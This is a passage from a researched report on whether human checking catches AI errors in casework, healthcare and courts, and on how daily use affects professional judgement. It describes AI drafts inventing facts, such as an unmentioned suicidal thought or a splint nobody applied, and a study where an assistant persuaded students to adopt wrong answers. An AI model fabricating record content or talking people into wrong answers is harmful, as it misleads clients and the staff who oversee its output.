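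In the last row of the table, the model alone would be wrong 2% of the time, and checking raises that to 2.8% because the checker introduces more errors than she corrects. With these values of *d* and *f*, checking reduces errors only when the model is wrong more than about 3.2% of the time. Checking may still be worthwhile below that rate if she catches dangerous errors and introduces trivial ones, since the formula gives the same weight to a misspelt street and a missed threat.

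A second check by Caddy's adviser helps less than one might expect. She could catch errors that the supervisor missed, and if each of them independently fixed 60% of the errors they saw, only 16% would remain. But she will probably catch much less than 60%, because she knows that a supervisor has already approved the answer and she asked the question because she was unsure.

A system's error rate also depends on what the agency counts as an error. Medguard, an i.AI research project, tested whether AI could find prescription problems in real NHS patient records. Experts reviewed 277 cases, and i.AI's *Building better frontline services* reports that the system detected every known problem, raised false alarms in 17% of patients, and identified all the issues with the correct actions in only 46.9% of cases. Its error rate could therefore be given as 0%, 17% or 53%. i.AI's summary doesn't specify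 where the model ran.

To estimate all three quantities for its own system, an agency can keep both the model's draft and the version that staff approved, and have an expert judge both versions for a random sample of outputs. It can estimate *e* from the drafts, and *d* and *f* by comparing the drafts with the approved versions.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

Checking every answer is slow, and some advisers in Caddy's pilot wanted to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases. The team began looking at self-approval for experienced advisers. It also planned a bank of vetted answers, which it called "100% accurate". Advisers would be able to use these answers without a supervisor, and the bank might eventually feed a chatbot for the public.

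Early accounts of Caddy describe a supervisor reviewing every answer. By the time more than 40 offices were using it, *Building better frontline services* described a tool that "routes responses for human checks when needed". The wording may just be loose, but it suggests that some answers now reach advisers without a supervisor's approval. That would be a problem for immigration questions, which only accredited organisations may advise on. SCVO's Q&A explains that Caddy fits those rules because it does not itself give advice, and a supervisor within the accredited organisation validates each answer.

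Under selective checking, a person can fix only the wrong answers that the software refers to her. With the starting values above, if it refers half of the wrong answers and she fixes 60% of those, 14% of all outputs stay wrong, compared with 9.6% if she checks everything. The best argument for accepting this is that she might fix more than 60% when she has fewer answers to read and more time for each. HARISSA made a similar trade-off on the medical exam questions, referring few of them to a person but letting about two thirds of the wrong answers through.

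Chohlas-Wood simulated selective checking of SNAP decisions before payment. American states have a strong reason to want such checks, because from October 2027 those whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the benefit costs. One strategy used a statistical model to rank cases by their risk of error, and reviewers then searched the riskiest cases. Another assumed a language model that read every file and flagged specific discrepancies, such as a wage that didn't match the payslip. The third combined the two, and reviewers checked the flags in order of risk before turning to cases without flags.

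Ranking by risk alone cost about seven times as much as the combination, mainly because a reviewer with a flag knows where to look. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer would spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors, but would spend ten minutes and correct 50% when searching a whole part of the case, such as earned income. The advantage persisted across a wide range of assumptions, but no language model read the files and no reviewer checked a flag. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that AI's ability to find these errors is largely unproven.

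The simulation assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file but none of the errors that leave no trace there. After human review, 64% of the visible errors would be corrected. In the combined strategy, reviewers don't search a flagged case any further. If the AI flags a miscopied wage in the file of a client who also has a job she never mentioned, the reviewer corrects the wage and closes the file, leaving the larger error in place.

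Referral by doubt fails in a similar way when the model is confidently mistaken. A confidence score reflects how well an answer fits patterns in the model's training and the text it was given. The invented sentence about the father's course fitted them very well, so the software would probably have rated it as safe. Outdated guidance is worse, because if the manual still gives last year's savings limit, the model will copy the wrong figure with near certainty, and asking it three times will produce the same answer. A bank of vetted answers has the same problem as soon as a rule changes.

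An agency that checks selectively can limit the damage by choosing some cases based on their consequences, whatever the software's confidence. For example, staff could check every letter that stops a benefit, while a letter that confirms an appointment could go out unchecked unless the software's confidence is low. The agency can also give each vetted answer an expiry date and withdraw it as soon as the page it is based on changes. Staff should also check a random sample of the outputs that the software rated as safe, because otherwise nobody will read them. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the limit of about 1% applies to these outputs too.

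## Do professionals catch the errors?

Professionals catch some of a model's errors, but the share varies greatly with the task and what they can check the output against. The earlier calculation of residual error assumed a checker fixes 60% of wrong outputs. Benefits caseworkers in one experiment were right less than 20% of the time after seeing a wrong suggestion, while law students with a well-designed tool caught most of its mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from cloud-hosted models or from suggestions researchers prepared in advance, and a small model may make different mistakes from a large one.

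### Food-benefit questions in Los Angeles

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday casework. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. They had four years' experience on average, and their job is to help people apply for many different benefits, not to rule on claims. For one question, they had to decide whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability.

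The questions were difficult on purpose. The researchers based them on the mistakes that auditors find in real SNAP cases, and two experts in such audits confirmed each answer. A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one.

The researchers generated the suggestions beforehand with OpenAI's cloud-hosted GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini instead of using a live chatbot. For each question, they picked the most helpful right answer and, where they had one, the most plausible wrong answer. This let them control how many wrong suggestions each caseworker saw, from none to 21.

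| Suggestions | Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | 49% |
| Low accuracy | 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| Medium accuracy | 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| High accuracy | 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even poor suggestions helped on average, because caseworkers got only half the questions right on their own. But most caseworkers would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. In the medium group, the suggestions were wrong 7% to 20% of the time, and the caseworkers' final answers were wrong 27% of the time.

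Caseworkers' accuracy also improved little once the suggestions were more than about 80% accurate, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". The plateau was most pronounced on the medium and hard questions. On hard questions, caseworkers got 22% right without help and 65% right when every suggestion they saw was correct, so they still answered about a third wrong after being shown the correct answer.

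### Trusting too much and too little

The researchers had both a correct and an incorrect suggestion for 35 of the questions. The caseworkers' accuracy on those questions shows how each kind of suggestion affected their answers.

| Question | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
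| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

On easy questions, a wrong chatbot suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%, which Gosciak and colleagues describe as a fall of about two thirds. Most caseworkers would have answered these questions correctly without the chatbot. They over-relied on it when they followed its wrong suggestions, and under-relied on it when they answered hard questions incorrectly despite a correct suggestion.

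The same people can make both mistakes because they can't tell which suggestions are wrong. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots.

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them right, and a caseworker follows 70% of the suggestions regardless of quality. She accepts 14 of the 20 wrong suggestions and rejects 24 of the 80 right ones. A warning to be more sceptical might lead her to accept fewer wrong suggestions, but she would also reject more right ones. To reduce both errors, she needs some way of telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

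The figures also allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. On easy questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy by 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by 45, so the chatbot must be right more than 81% of the time. The break-even point is about 56% for medium questions and 17% for hard ones. Nava's actual chatbot, which the company built for caseworkers like these, was right 85% of the time on the study's questions. That is far above the break-even point for hard questions but only slightly above it for easy ones.

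These thresholds are uncertain because there were only four easy questions. The researchers also sorted the questions by the control group's scores, so a question that a few people guessed correctly might count as easy. This probably exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions on easy questions and the benefit from right ones on hard questions.

Gosciak and colleagues consider ignoring correct suggestions a much larger problem than accepting wrong ones, given how accurate chatbots are likely to become. That is reasonable if the aim is to maximise the number of right answers. But a client whose caseworker ignores a correct suggestion gets the advice she would have got anyway, while a client whose caseworker accepts a wrong one may lose a benefit she would have received without the software.

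### What the experiment leaves out

The researchers asked participants not to use Google or any other tool, so the experiment tested whether caseworkers could recognise a wrong answer from memory. That is harder than the check in the opening case, where the caseworker could read the notes. The researchers also deliberately chose wrong suggestions that were unusually plausible.

Other features made the task easier than real work. Caseworkers didn't have to phrase a question for the chatbot, and they picked from four or five answers. Nava's chatbot was right 85% of the time on 89 multiple-choice questions but 76% of the time when it answered the same questions in its own words. About half of the questions reflected situations the caseworkers met day to day.

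About 37% of participants failed an attention check that told them to choose an answer they would not otherwise pick. Gosciak and colleagues kept these people in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work. Excluding them did not change the direction of the results. The suggestions saved almost no time, as the typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

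### A real chatbot, used about once a week

*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) reports on the same 125-person trial and on a separate pilot of Nava's chatbot. Its headline figure, a 40% improvement in accuracy, comes from the trial and is a relative gain, equivalent to about 20 percentage points.

In the pilot, 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County had access to the chatbot for 14 weeks through a web tool for looking up benefits. The chatbot searched sources that Nava had vetted, linked to them, and was meant to flag questions that were out of scope. Chen and colleagues don't specify in their summary where the model ran. The caseworkers themselves checked the chatbot's answers.

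About 65% of the caseworkers used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over the pilot, but it declined least at sites that took an active part in training and had managers and colleagues who encouraged it. Offices that had brief contact with clients used it more than those that managed cases over a long period. 40% of respondents were enthusiastic about recommending it and, judging by the overall score, about 29% were unenthusiastic.

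Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* attributes the decline to a lack of continuing support from organisations. That may be part of the cause, but a caseworker who has learned how SNAP treats cash gifts also has no reason to ask again. The published findings on the pilot concern use, satisfaction and workload, so they can't show whether the advice staff stopped using was good or bad. A caseworker who asks one question a week also gets little practice at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

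### Clinicians and drafts written for them

Hospitals have tried AI drafts on a much larger scale, mainly for replies to patients' messages on online portals. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. The live pilots mostly used OpenAI's cloud-hosted GPT-4 inside hospital record systems. Clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them, and the time savings were inconsistent.

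NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians used AI-drafted replies about 20% of the time in a ten-month study of more than 55,000 patient messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but kept more than a tenth of its wording in only about a quarter of the 919. The drafts may not have been worth using, so low use isn't necessarily under-reliance. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which errors and unnecessary detail left physicians with more editing to do.

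The number of edits is a poor measure of safety, because a doctor can rewrite the greeting and leave a wrong instruction in place. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) measures safety more directly by using a second AI system to look for errors. The system flagged an average of 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians had used, against 0.69 in the comparison drafts. This suggests that clinicians tend to choose the better drafts. But the drafts they chose still had 27 possible errors per 100, and the figures don't show how many of these the clinicians removed before sending.

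*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that five of six emergency physicians removed an invented statement from an AI-drafted discharge note. The draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. The physician who left the statement in was the least experienced. A single error can't establish a detection rate, but this one was a plain factual claim that a doctor could check against the patient's record.

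Human checking has also worked well on notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often look wrong on the page, but the review warns that omissions may be particularly difficult to find.

Experiments with planted errors give a cleaner measure because the researchers know where every error is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest, by Dratsch and colleagues, which used mammograms instead of text. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

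| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Unlike the emergency physicians, they had no record that could settle the question, because classifying a mammogram is a matter of interpretation. Deciding whether a case note shows progress also takes interpretation, so it is more like reading the mammogram than checking for the splint.

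Some proposed systems nevertheless depend on perfect checking. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* tested an open-weight model that drafted letters for cancer patients, and expert clinicians thought most drafts would take low to moderate effort to edit. According to the paper, the workflow assumes that reviewers will detect every critical error, but over-reliance on the model may make them miss some.

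### Court files with the evidence attached

The most encouraging results come from debt cases in Los Angeles. When a company sues someone over a debt and gets no response, it can ask the court for a default judgment, which lets it collect without a trial. Court staff are supposed to check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year and that its attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

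Unaided review of this sort misses a lot. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that serious, and the court had rejected none of the six on the grounds the researchers checked.

Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each of seven requirements, using OpenAI's cloud-hosted GPT-4.1. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. With the assistant, average accuracy on each requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher, at about 94% compared with 88%, so students made roughly half as many errors. They were also 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement.

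The students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, though the difference could be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes and took most of its good advice, whereas the SNAP caseworkers usually did worse than their chatbot. The students with the assistant still accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

The assistant's citations probably explain much of this. It first finds the relevant pages and has the model copy out the important quotations and tables. Ordinary software then searches for each one in the original files and discards any it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation using the passages that remain. This prevents it from citing a quotation that doesn't exist.

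A case file averages about 55 pages, and a reviewer working without the assistant has to search it for the date of the last payment. The assistant shows her the date, the sentence it came from and a link to the highlighted page, so she can confirm it in seconds. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the date requirement and from 86% to 95% on the amount of the debt. It rose only from 90% to 91% when students just had to compare the request with the original complaint, because they already knew where to look.

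Still, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the citations, because no group saw recommendations without them. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people tend to accept more of a model's wrong answers when it merely explains its reasoning, whereas evidence they can check themselves can reduce over-reliance. In an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, AI highlighting in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone brought no benefit.

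Unlike court staff, the students also worked from an explicit checklist and had up to ten minutes per case. There were few serious defects. Among 11 reviews of cases that the court should have rejected outright, unaided students rejected about eight and assisted students about nine.

### Flags and feedback

Besides citing a source, software can point out where a claim conflicts with it. In the opening case, it might highlight "completed" in the answer and "booked" in the note. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on claims about an online shop's data. They recruited 90 people online whose jobs involved data analysis and showed each of them ten statements, four of them wrong. One wrong statement put American visits at over 2,000 times the Colombian figure, when the data gave 1,844.

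Participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Those who saw only the statements mostly believed the wrong ones, rating them 1.63 on average. The average was 0.03 among those who could read the computer code behind the statements, and −2.17 among those who saw the steps of the calculation in plain form, with the mismatch in red. This last group also gave the correct statements the highest ratings of the three groups, so the red marking hadn't made people suspicious of everything.

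The researchers made sure that every error was flagged and every flag was correct, so participants only had to trust the flags. They were also rating statements, which is easier than deciding what to tell a client. Real flagging software would miss some errors. A caseworker used to seeing wrong sentences marked in red might read the unmarked ones less carefully, and this experiment couldn't detect that.

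Another way to help people judge a tool is to tell them when it has been wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology undergraduates discuss five tricky science and logic questions with OpenAI's cloud-hosted GPT-4.5. The researchers chose which answer the model argued for. Its answer was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and in the fifth the model always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students adopted its answer to the fifth question.

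| After each conversation | Assistant previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student learns the correct answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student learns nothing | 90% | 88% | 89% |

When students received no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Students had been unsure of their original answers to the fifth question, which made them easy to sway. In a later experiment, the assistant argued against correct answers that students were about 95% confident in. Students without feedback still yielded to the consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time, compared with 21% for students who had learned the correct answers along the way.

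Caseworkers' situation differs greatly from that of undergraduates arguing about physics with a model told to mislead them, but most caseworkers also work without feedback. An adviser who gives a client the wrong savings limit may never find out. An agency could provide some feedback by showing staff a few of the model's confirmed errors each month. Jones and colleagues also found that a one-line answer from the assistant persuaded students less often than a conversation did (17% against 42%). This is a reason to prefer tools that present passages over tools that generate arguments.

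### Does a human check make a flawed tool look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, objects to relying on human oversight without evidence that it works. His 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policies that called for it. Their premise is that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the research mostly shows otherwise, since people accept bad advice and override good advice.

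Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. An agency can adopt a flawed tool that it could not defend on its merits by pointing out that a person has the final say. The public gets a false sense of security, and blame shifts from the managers and vendors who chose the tool to the frontline worker who failed to catch its error. Green distrusts reassurances like Allegheny County's, which defended its child-welfare tool by saying that staff make the final decisions. He would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

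The caseworker and mammogram experiments support his view of what people can do. But in the debt cases, a design that researchers had tested roughly halved the reviewers' errors. Unaided staff aren't a safe alternative either, as the court's six missed defects show. Even the SNAP caseworkers gave more correct answers with a mediocre chatbot than with none. Refusing every tool that people can't check perfectly would leave clients with the mistakes that staff already make.

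This reply answers only part of Green's argument. He asks for evidence that a particular form of oversight works, and the court experiment provides some. But the experiment doesn't justify a policy that simply tells staff to review whatever the software produces. It also doesn't show that court attorneys with four minutes per case would do as well as students with ten, so Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

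Whether professionals catch a given tool's errors depends first on whether checking an answer is much quicker than working it out. Checking the debt assistant's answers is much quicker because the evidence is one click away, but checking a summary of a child's file for omissions is not. Staff also need time to open the source and enough knowledge to see when it doesn't support the claim. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as eligibility.

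The check also has to come early enough. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment on Alibaba's shopping site, studied customer-service workers who supervised an AI system while it talked directly to customers. Workers could rescue a conversation when the system handed over a problem beyond its abilities. They did much less well, and put in less effort, when it handed over a customer who was already frustrated. Customer ratings are not a measure of casework errors, but the result favours arrangements such as Caddy's early pilot, in which a supervisor saw each answer before the adviser did.

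Finally, someone must be willing to withdraw the tool if staff can't catch its mistakes. An agency can test whether staff catch them by adding known errors to some drafts on closed cases, mixing these with correct drafts, and counting how many of each staff change under normal time pressure. If managers would keep using the tool whatever the result, Green's criticism applies to them, however good the design.

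## What happens to professional judgement in daily use?

The caseworker in the opening case could tell from the notes that the father might not have finished his course, but not what his missed session meant. He missed it because his shifts changed. He may be avoiding the course, or he may be trying to keep a job that the family needs. To decide, she has to consider how he behaves with his children, whether he tried to rebook, and how bad it would be if she was wrong to trust him. A search can find only what somebody wrote down, while professional judgement also draws on things nobody recorded, such as a child who goes quiet when his father walks in. She also has to defend the decision she makes.

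### Discretion at the front line

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of such decisions in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with people face to face, and argued that their daily choices become, in effect, the policy that the public experiences. They have discretion because no set of rules can cover every situation they meet. Their agencies' goals are often vague or contradictory, and they rarely have enough time for all their clients.

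The Canadian caseworker who unwillingly mediated between separated parents had to work with goals like that. A manager could reasonably mark the mediation step in her plan as not done, and a front-line colleague could just as reasonably count her work as progress. Both would have read the same note, so a more accurate model wouldn't settle the disagreement. A model limited to yes or no gives one of these two answers, and a manager looking at a chart of the results can't tell that staff might dispute it. Whoever worded the prompt has then exercised some of the caseworker's discretion for her, probably without realising it.

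Lipsky did not think discretion was always good for clients. Overloaded workers take shortcuts, such as favouring the people who seem most likely to succeed or sorting people by stereotype. A tool that shows every caseworker the same forgotten notes might make some of those decisions fairer. But his account also suggests that overloaded workers will turn checking AI drafts into a quick routine, and that new demand will fill whatever time the tool frees. Interviews with British social workers contain signs of both.

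### AI note-taking in British social work

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published *Scribe and Prejudice* in February 2026. It is a study of tools that record a conversation, transcribe it and use a language model to write it up as a case note or assessment. The researchers worked across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law. One of the researchers, Oliver Bruff, said in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that most of the 39 interviews were with social workers who had used the tools, and the others were with senior managers and technical experts.

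Microsoft Copilot and Magic Notes, from the British company Beam, are the best-known tools in the field, and both are cloud services. The social worker who had held the conversation normally checked the draft. A council that moved the same kind of tool onto its own server would have more control over the recordings, but its staff would have no more time to read the drafts.

These tools have spread quickly. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, wrote for Global Government Forum that 85 local authorities used one of them in 2025. She attributes this to social workers spending only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they serve.

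Most of the interviewees liked the tools. Some said they now spent half as long on documents, though others saved only two or three minutes at a time. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one who no longer turns on her laptop at weekends and another who "can't imagine doing my job without it". Some neurodivergent and disabled staff found that the tools made the job far more accessible. These are users' own estimates, and people who had given up on a tool were probably less likely to be interviewed.

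The same users described serious errors. One draft said that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any, and the social worker noticed and removed the sentence. Other drafts contained wrong names or what one worker called "gibberish", and a conversation about somebody's cat ended up on a child's file. Some drafts described people in stiff, clinical language, and one social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific". Health records have similar problems. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found such mistakes in notes from AI tools.

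Bruff told the CELCIS audience that none of the interviewees admitted to letting errors into their own records, because they were all confident that they caught them. Several had seen errors in their colleagues' records. Some of the interviewees' confidence must be misplaced, unless the researchers interviewed only careful workers.

Social workers spent from about two minutes to an hour checking a draft. The quickest checks were a single read for glaring mistakes before pasting the draft into the council's system, while the longest went through it line by line. Some interviewees felt they had not had enough training to benefit from the tool. Blackmore (2026), in slides on social work and AI, reports that 86% of social workers who graduated in the past five years had no specific preparation for using AI in practice.

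### Why the check gets shorter

Councils buy these tools to save time, but checking the drafts uses up some or all of that time. Suppose a visit used to take two hours to write up, and the tool halves that. An hour of careful checking would cancel the entire saving, as some interviewees found. A two-minute check would preserve 58 minutes of it, but the social worker could only judge whether the draft sounds right, because the transcript of an hour's conversation has perhaps 9,000 words and takes more than half an hour to read.

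Managers seldom ask whether staff have checked the tool's output. One social worker told the researchers that her team mostly talked about how much time the tool had saved, "rather than a quality aspect". Managers described pressure to show a return on the investment, and one wanted to find out whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. Eichler (2026) reports in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that the council hopes an AI tool will help replace more than 20 jobs it is cutting. If a budget cut already relies on the hours saved, staff cannot use those hours for checking.

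National government promotes the tools in the same terms. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) highlights a pilot in Swindon, where an unnamed AI tool cut administrative time by 63%. The average time to write up an assessment fell from four hours to an hour and a half, and the conversation with the client fell from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. Together the two stages took two hours instead of five and a half, and more than a quarter of the saving came from shortening the conversation.

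Shorter conversations are an odd result for a tool meant to give staff more time with people. They may have covered the same topics in less time because nobody had to stop and take notes, or clients may have had less chance to bring up something difficult. The Department for Education does not report how long staff spent on checking or what errors they found. The guidance it was announcing, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), is non-statutory and applies only to England.

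Drafts are also hard to check because they read well. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools use a language model to fill gaps where the sound is poor or there is a long silence. The model is therefore most likely to invent something where there is least audio to check it against. A long silence may also come from a client who is struggling to answer, which is when an accurate record matters most.

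Bias can be even harder to notice. Parker gives the example of summaries that consistently treat men and women slightly differently. Each summary might look acceptable to the social worker who checks it, because the difference shows up only when somebody compares hundreds of them.

The remaining safeguard is the social worker's memory of the visit, which fades each day. That afternoon, she may remember that the client said "I'm tired of all this" about the paperwork. A week later, if the draft lists low mood and hopelessness, she may half-remember the conversation that way. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) reports this kind of worry among English councils. Participants found it hard to separate what a person had said, what the AI had inferred and what the practitioner had concluded. They feared that summaries would shape a practitioner's judgement even when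 she remained formally responsible for it. Lacey spoke to four suppliers and two sector bodies and ran a session with 54 people, so the briefing is good evidence of what worries practitioners but doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

### Is writing the note part of the work?

Some social workers object to AI drafts even when they are accurate. They think a caseworker works out her view of a case by writing, because she has to choose where to begin, which events belong together and what to leave out. When she tries to write "the father has engaged well with the course", she may realise that she doesn't know whether he tried to rebook a missed session, a gap she could miss when reading a finished draft. Interviewees in the Ada Lovelace study worried about losing their own voice and professional judgement. Lacey's participants were particularly concerned about students and new staff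 who have not yet learned to record and analyse a case.

Some experimental evidence supports this view, though not from casework. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. People evidently remember less of a text they didn't compose. But a social worker who attended the meeting can remember it as well as the text, whereas an essay writer who relies on ChatGPT has little to remember besides the text.

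Supporters of the tools reply that note-taking gets in the way of the conversation. Stephen Morgan introduced Magic Notes in Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural area of Scotland where he runs social work services. His children and families staff had been working nine hours of unpaid overtime a week. He told the webinar that people estimated that stopping to take notes took up 30% to 40% of the time in some complex supervision meetings. He reported that staff now feel more present in conversations and that a pilot team saved up to nine hours a week on administration. Bruff's interviewees described similar benefits. One used the time saved to message children and ask how school had gone, which she previously couldn't fit in.

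This evidence comes from the people who use the tools or bought them, and nobody has measured whether clients get better help. Morgan planned to repeat his study of staff time once the tools had been in full use for a year, which should at least show whether staff spend their time differently.

The two sides are mostly talking about different moments. Typing during a visit takes attention away from the client, while writing an assessment afterwards can help the social worker think. A tool can remove the need to type during the visit and still leave the writing to the social worker. According to CASCAIDr, some social workers already use the tool to record and then write their own reports. Others never record clients and dictate their notes afterwards, so they still have to decide what to say.

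An agency could reasonably let a model write up a phone call about a changed appointment. For an assessment, the model could draft the factual account of the visit, and the professional could write the part that explains what the facts mean. This would save less time than a complete draft, but it would make responsibility clearer, since the professional would have written every interpretation in the document.

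### What peer support workers said

Peer specialists have lived through mental health or substance use problems and help others who face them. Clients trust them because of that experience, which no model has. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 16 peer specialists and 10 service users at Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey (CSPNJ), an organisation run by people with such experience. The researchers used comic strips to help participants with little technical knowledge discuss how an AI system might fit into a support session.

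Participants saw some promise in such a system but thought its advice might be too generic for local conditions. They also feared that it could disturb the relationship between peer specialist and service user. A service user who has just described losing her home may react badly if the peer specialist turns to a screen for the next question. Peer specialists worried that automation would weaken their authority and, over time, their skills. Peng and colleagues concluded that the model could strengthen or undermine the peer specialist's position, depending on how an organisation introduces and limits it.

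*PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that an overlapping team built with the same organisation. The peer worker types in a service user's situation, gets suggested goals, local services, likely benefits and follow-up questions, and decides what to do with them. The assistant uses OpenAI's cloud-hosted GPT-4.

The design limits what the model can make up. To suggest services, it searches a database of more than 1,300 services that CSPNJ's peer workers have vetted. To assess eligibility for benefits, the model only extracts facts such as age, income and savings from the description. Ordinary formulas that the developers wrote from official eligibility rules then work out whether the person is likely to qualify. If the model misreads the income, the formula will still give a wrong answer, but the peer worker can check one number more easily than a paragraph of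 reasoning.

Nine peer workers and six service users tried PeerCoPilot and GPT-4o Mini on invented cases. One case was a 19-year-old construction worker in temporary housing who had no identity documents. All nine peer workers said they would use PeerCoPilot. Six preferred its goals and questions to GPT-4o Mini's. Four thought PeerCoPilot found better services, and one preferred the services GPT-4o Mini found. The researchers and two experts also examined the services that each tool suggested for two cases.

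| Measure | PeerCoPilot | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with contact details | 100% | 56% |
| Suggestions with a bad link | 0% | 11% |
| Services that CSPNJ peer workers had verified | 92% | 48% |
| Usefulness, health case (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Usefulness, housing case (out of 5) | 3.7 | 4.4 |

PeerCoPilot did worse on housing because its database listed fewer housing services. All its links worked, but the experts found its suggestions less useful than those of a model with no vetted list. A peer worker who knows the local shelters would notice the missing services at once, but a new colleague might assume that the verified list was complete.

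In a small pilot, PeerCoPilot made writing a wellness plan about 10% faster. Five to ten peer workers at CSPNJ were using it when the results were published. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that such assistants can weaken critical thinking and create dependence, and they present theirs as a source of extra material for peer workers. Their tests measured whether people liked the tool and whether its suggestions were sound, but not whether peer workers notice a bad suggestion or still think of good questions by themselves after using it for a year.

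### Do professionals lose skill?

Nobody appears to have measured how daily use affects professional judgement in casework. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on live video during bowel examinations. The software recognises images and does not use a language model. Doctors used it for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after it was introduced.

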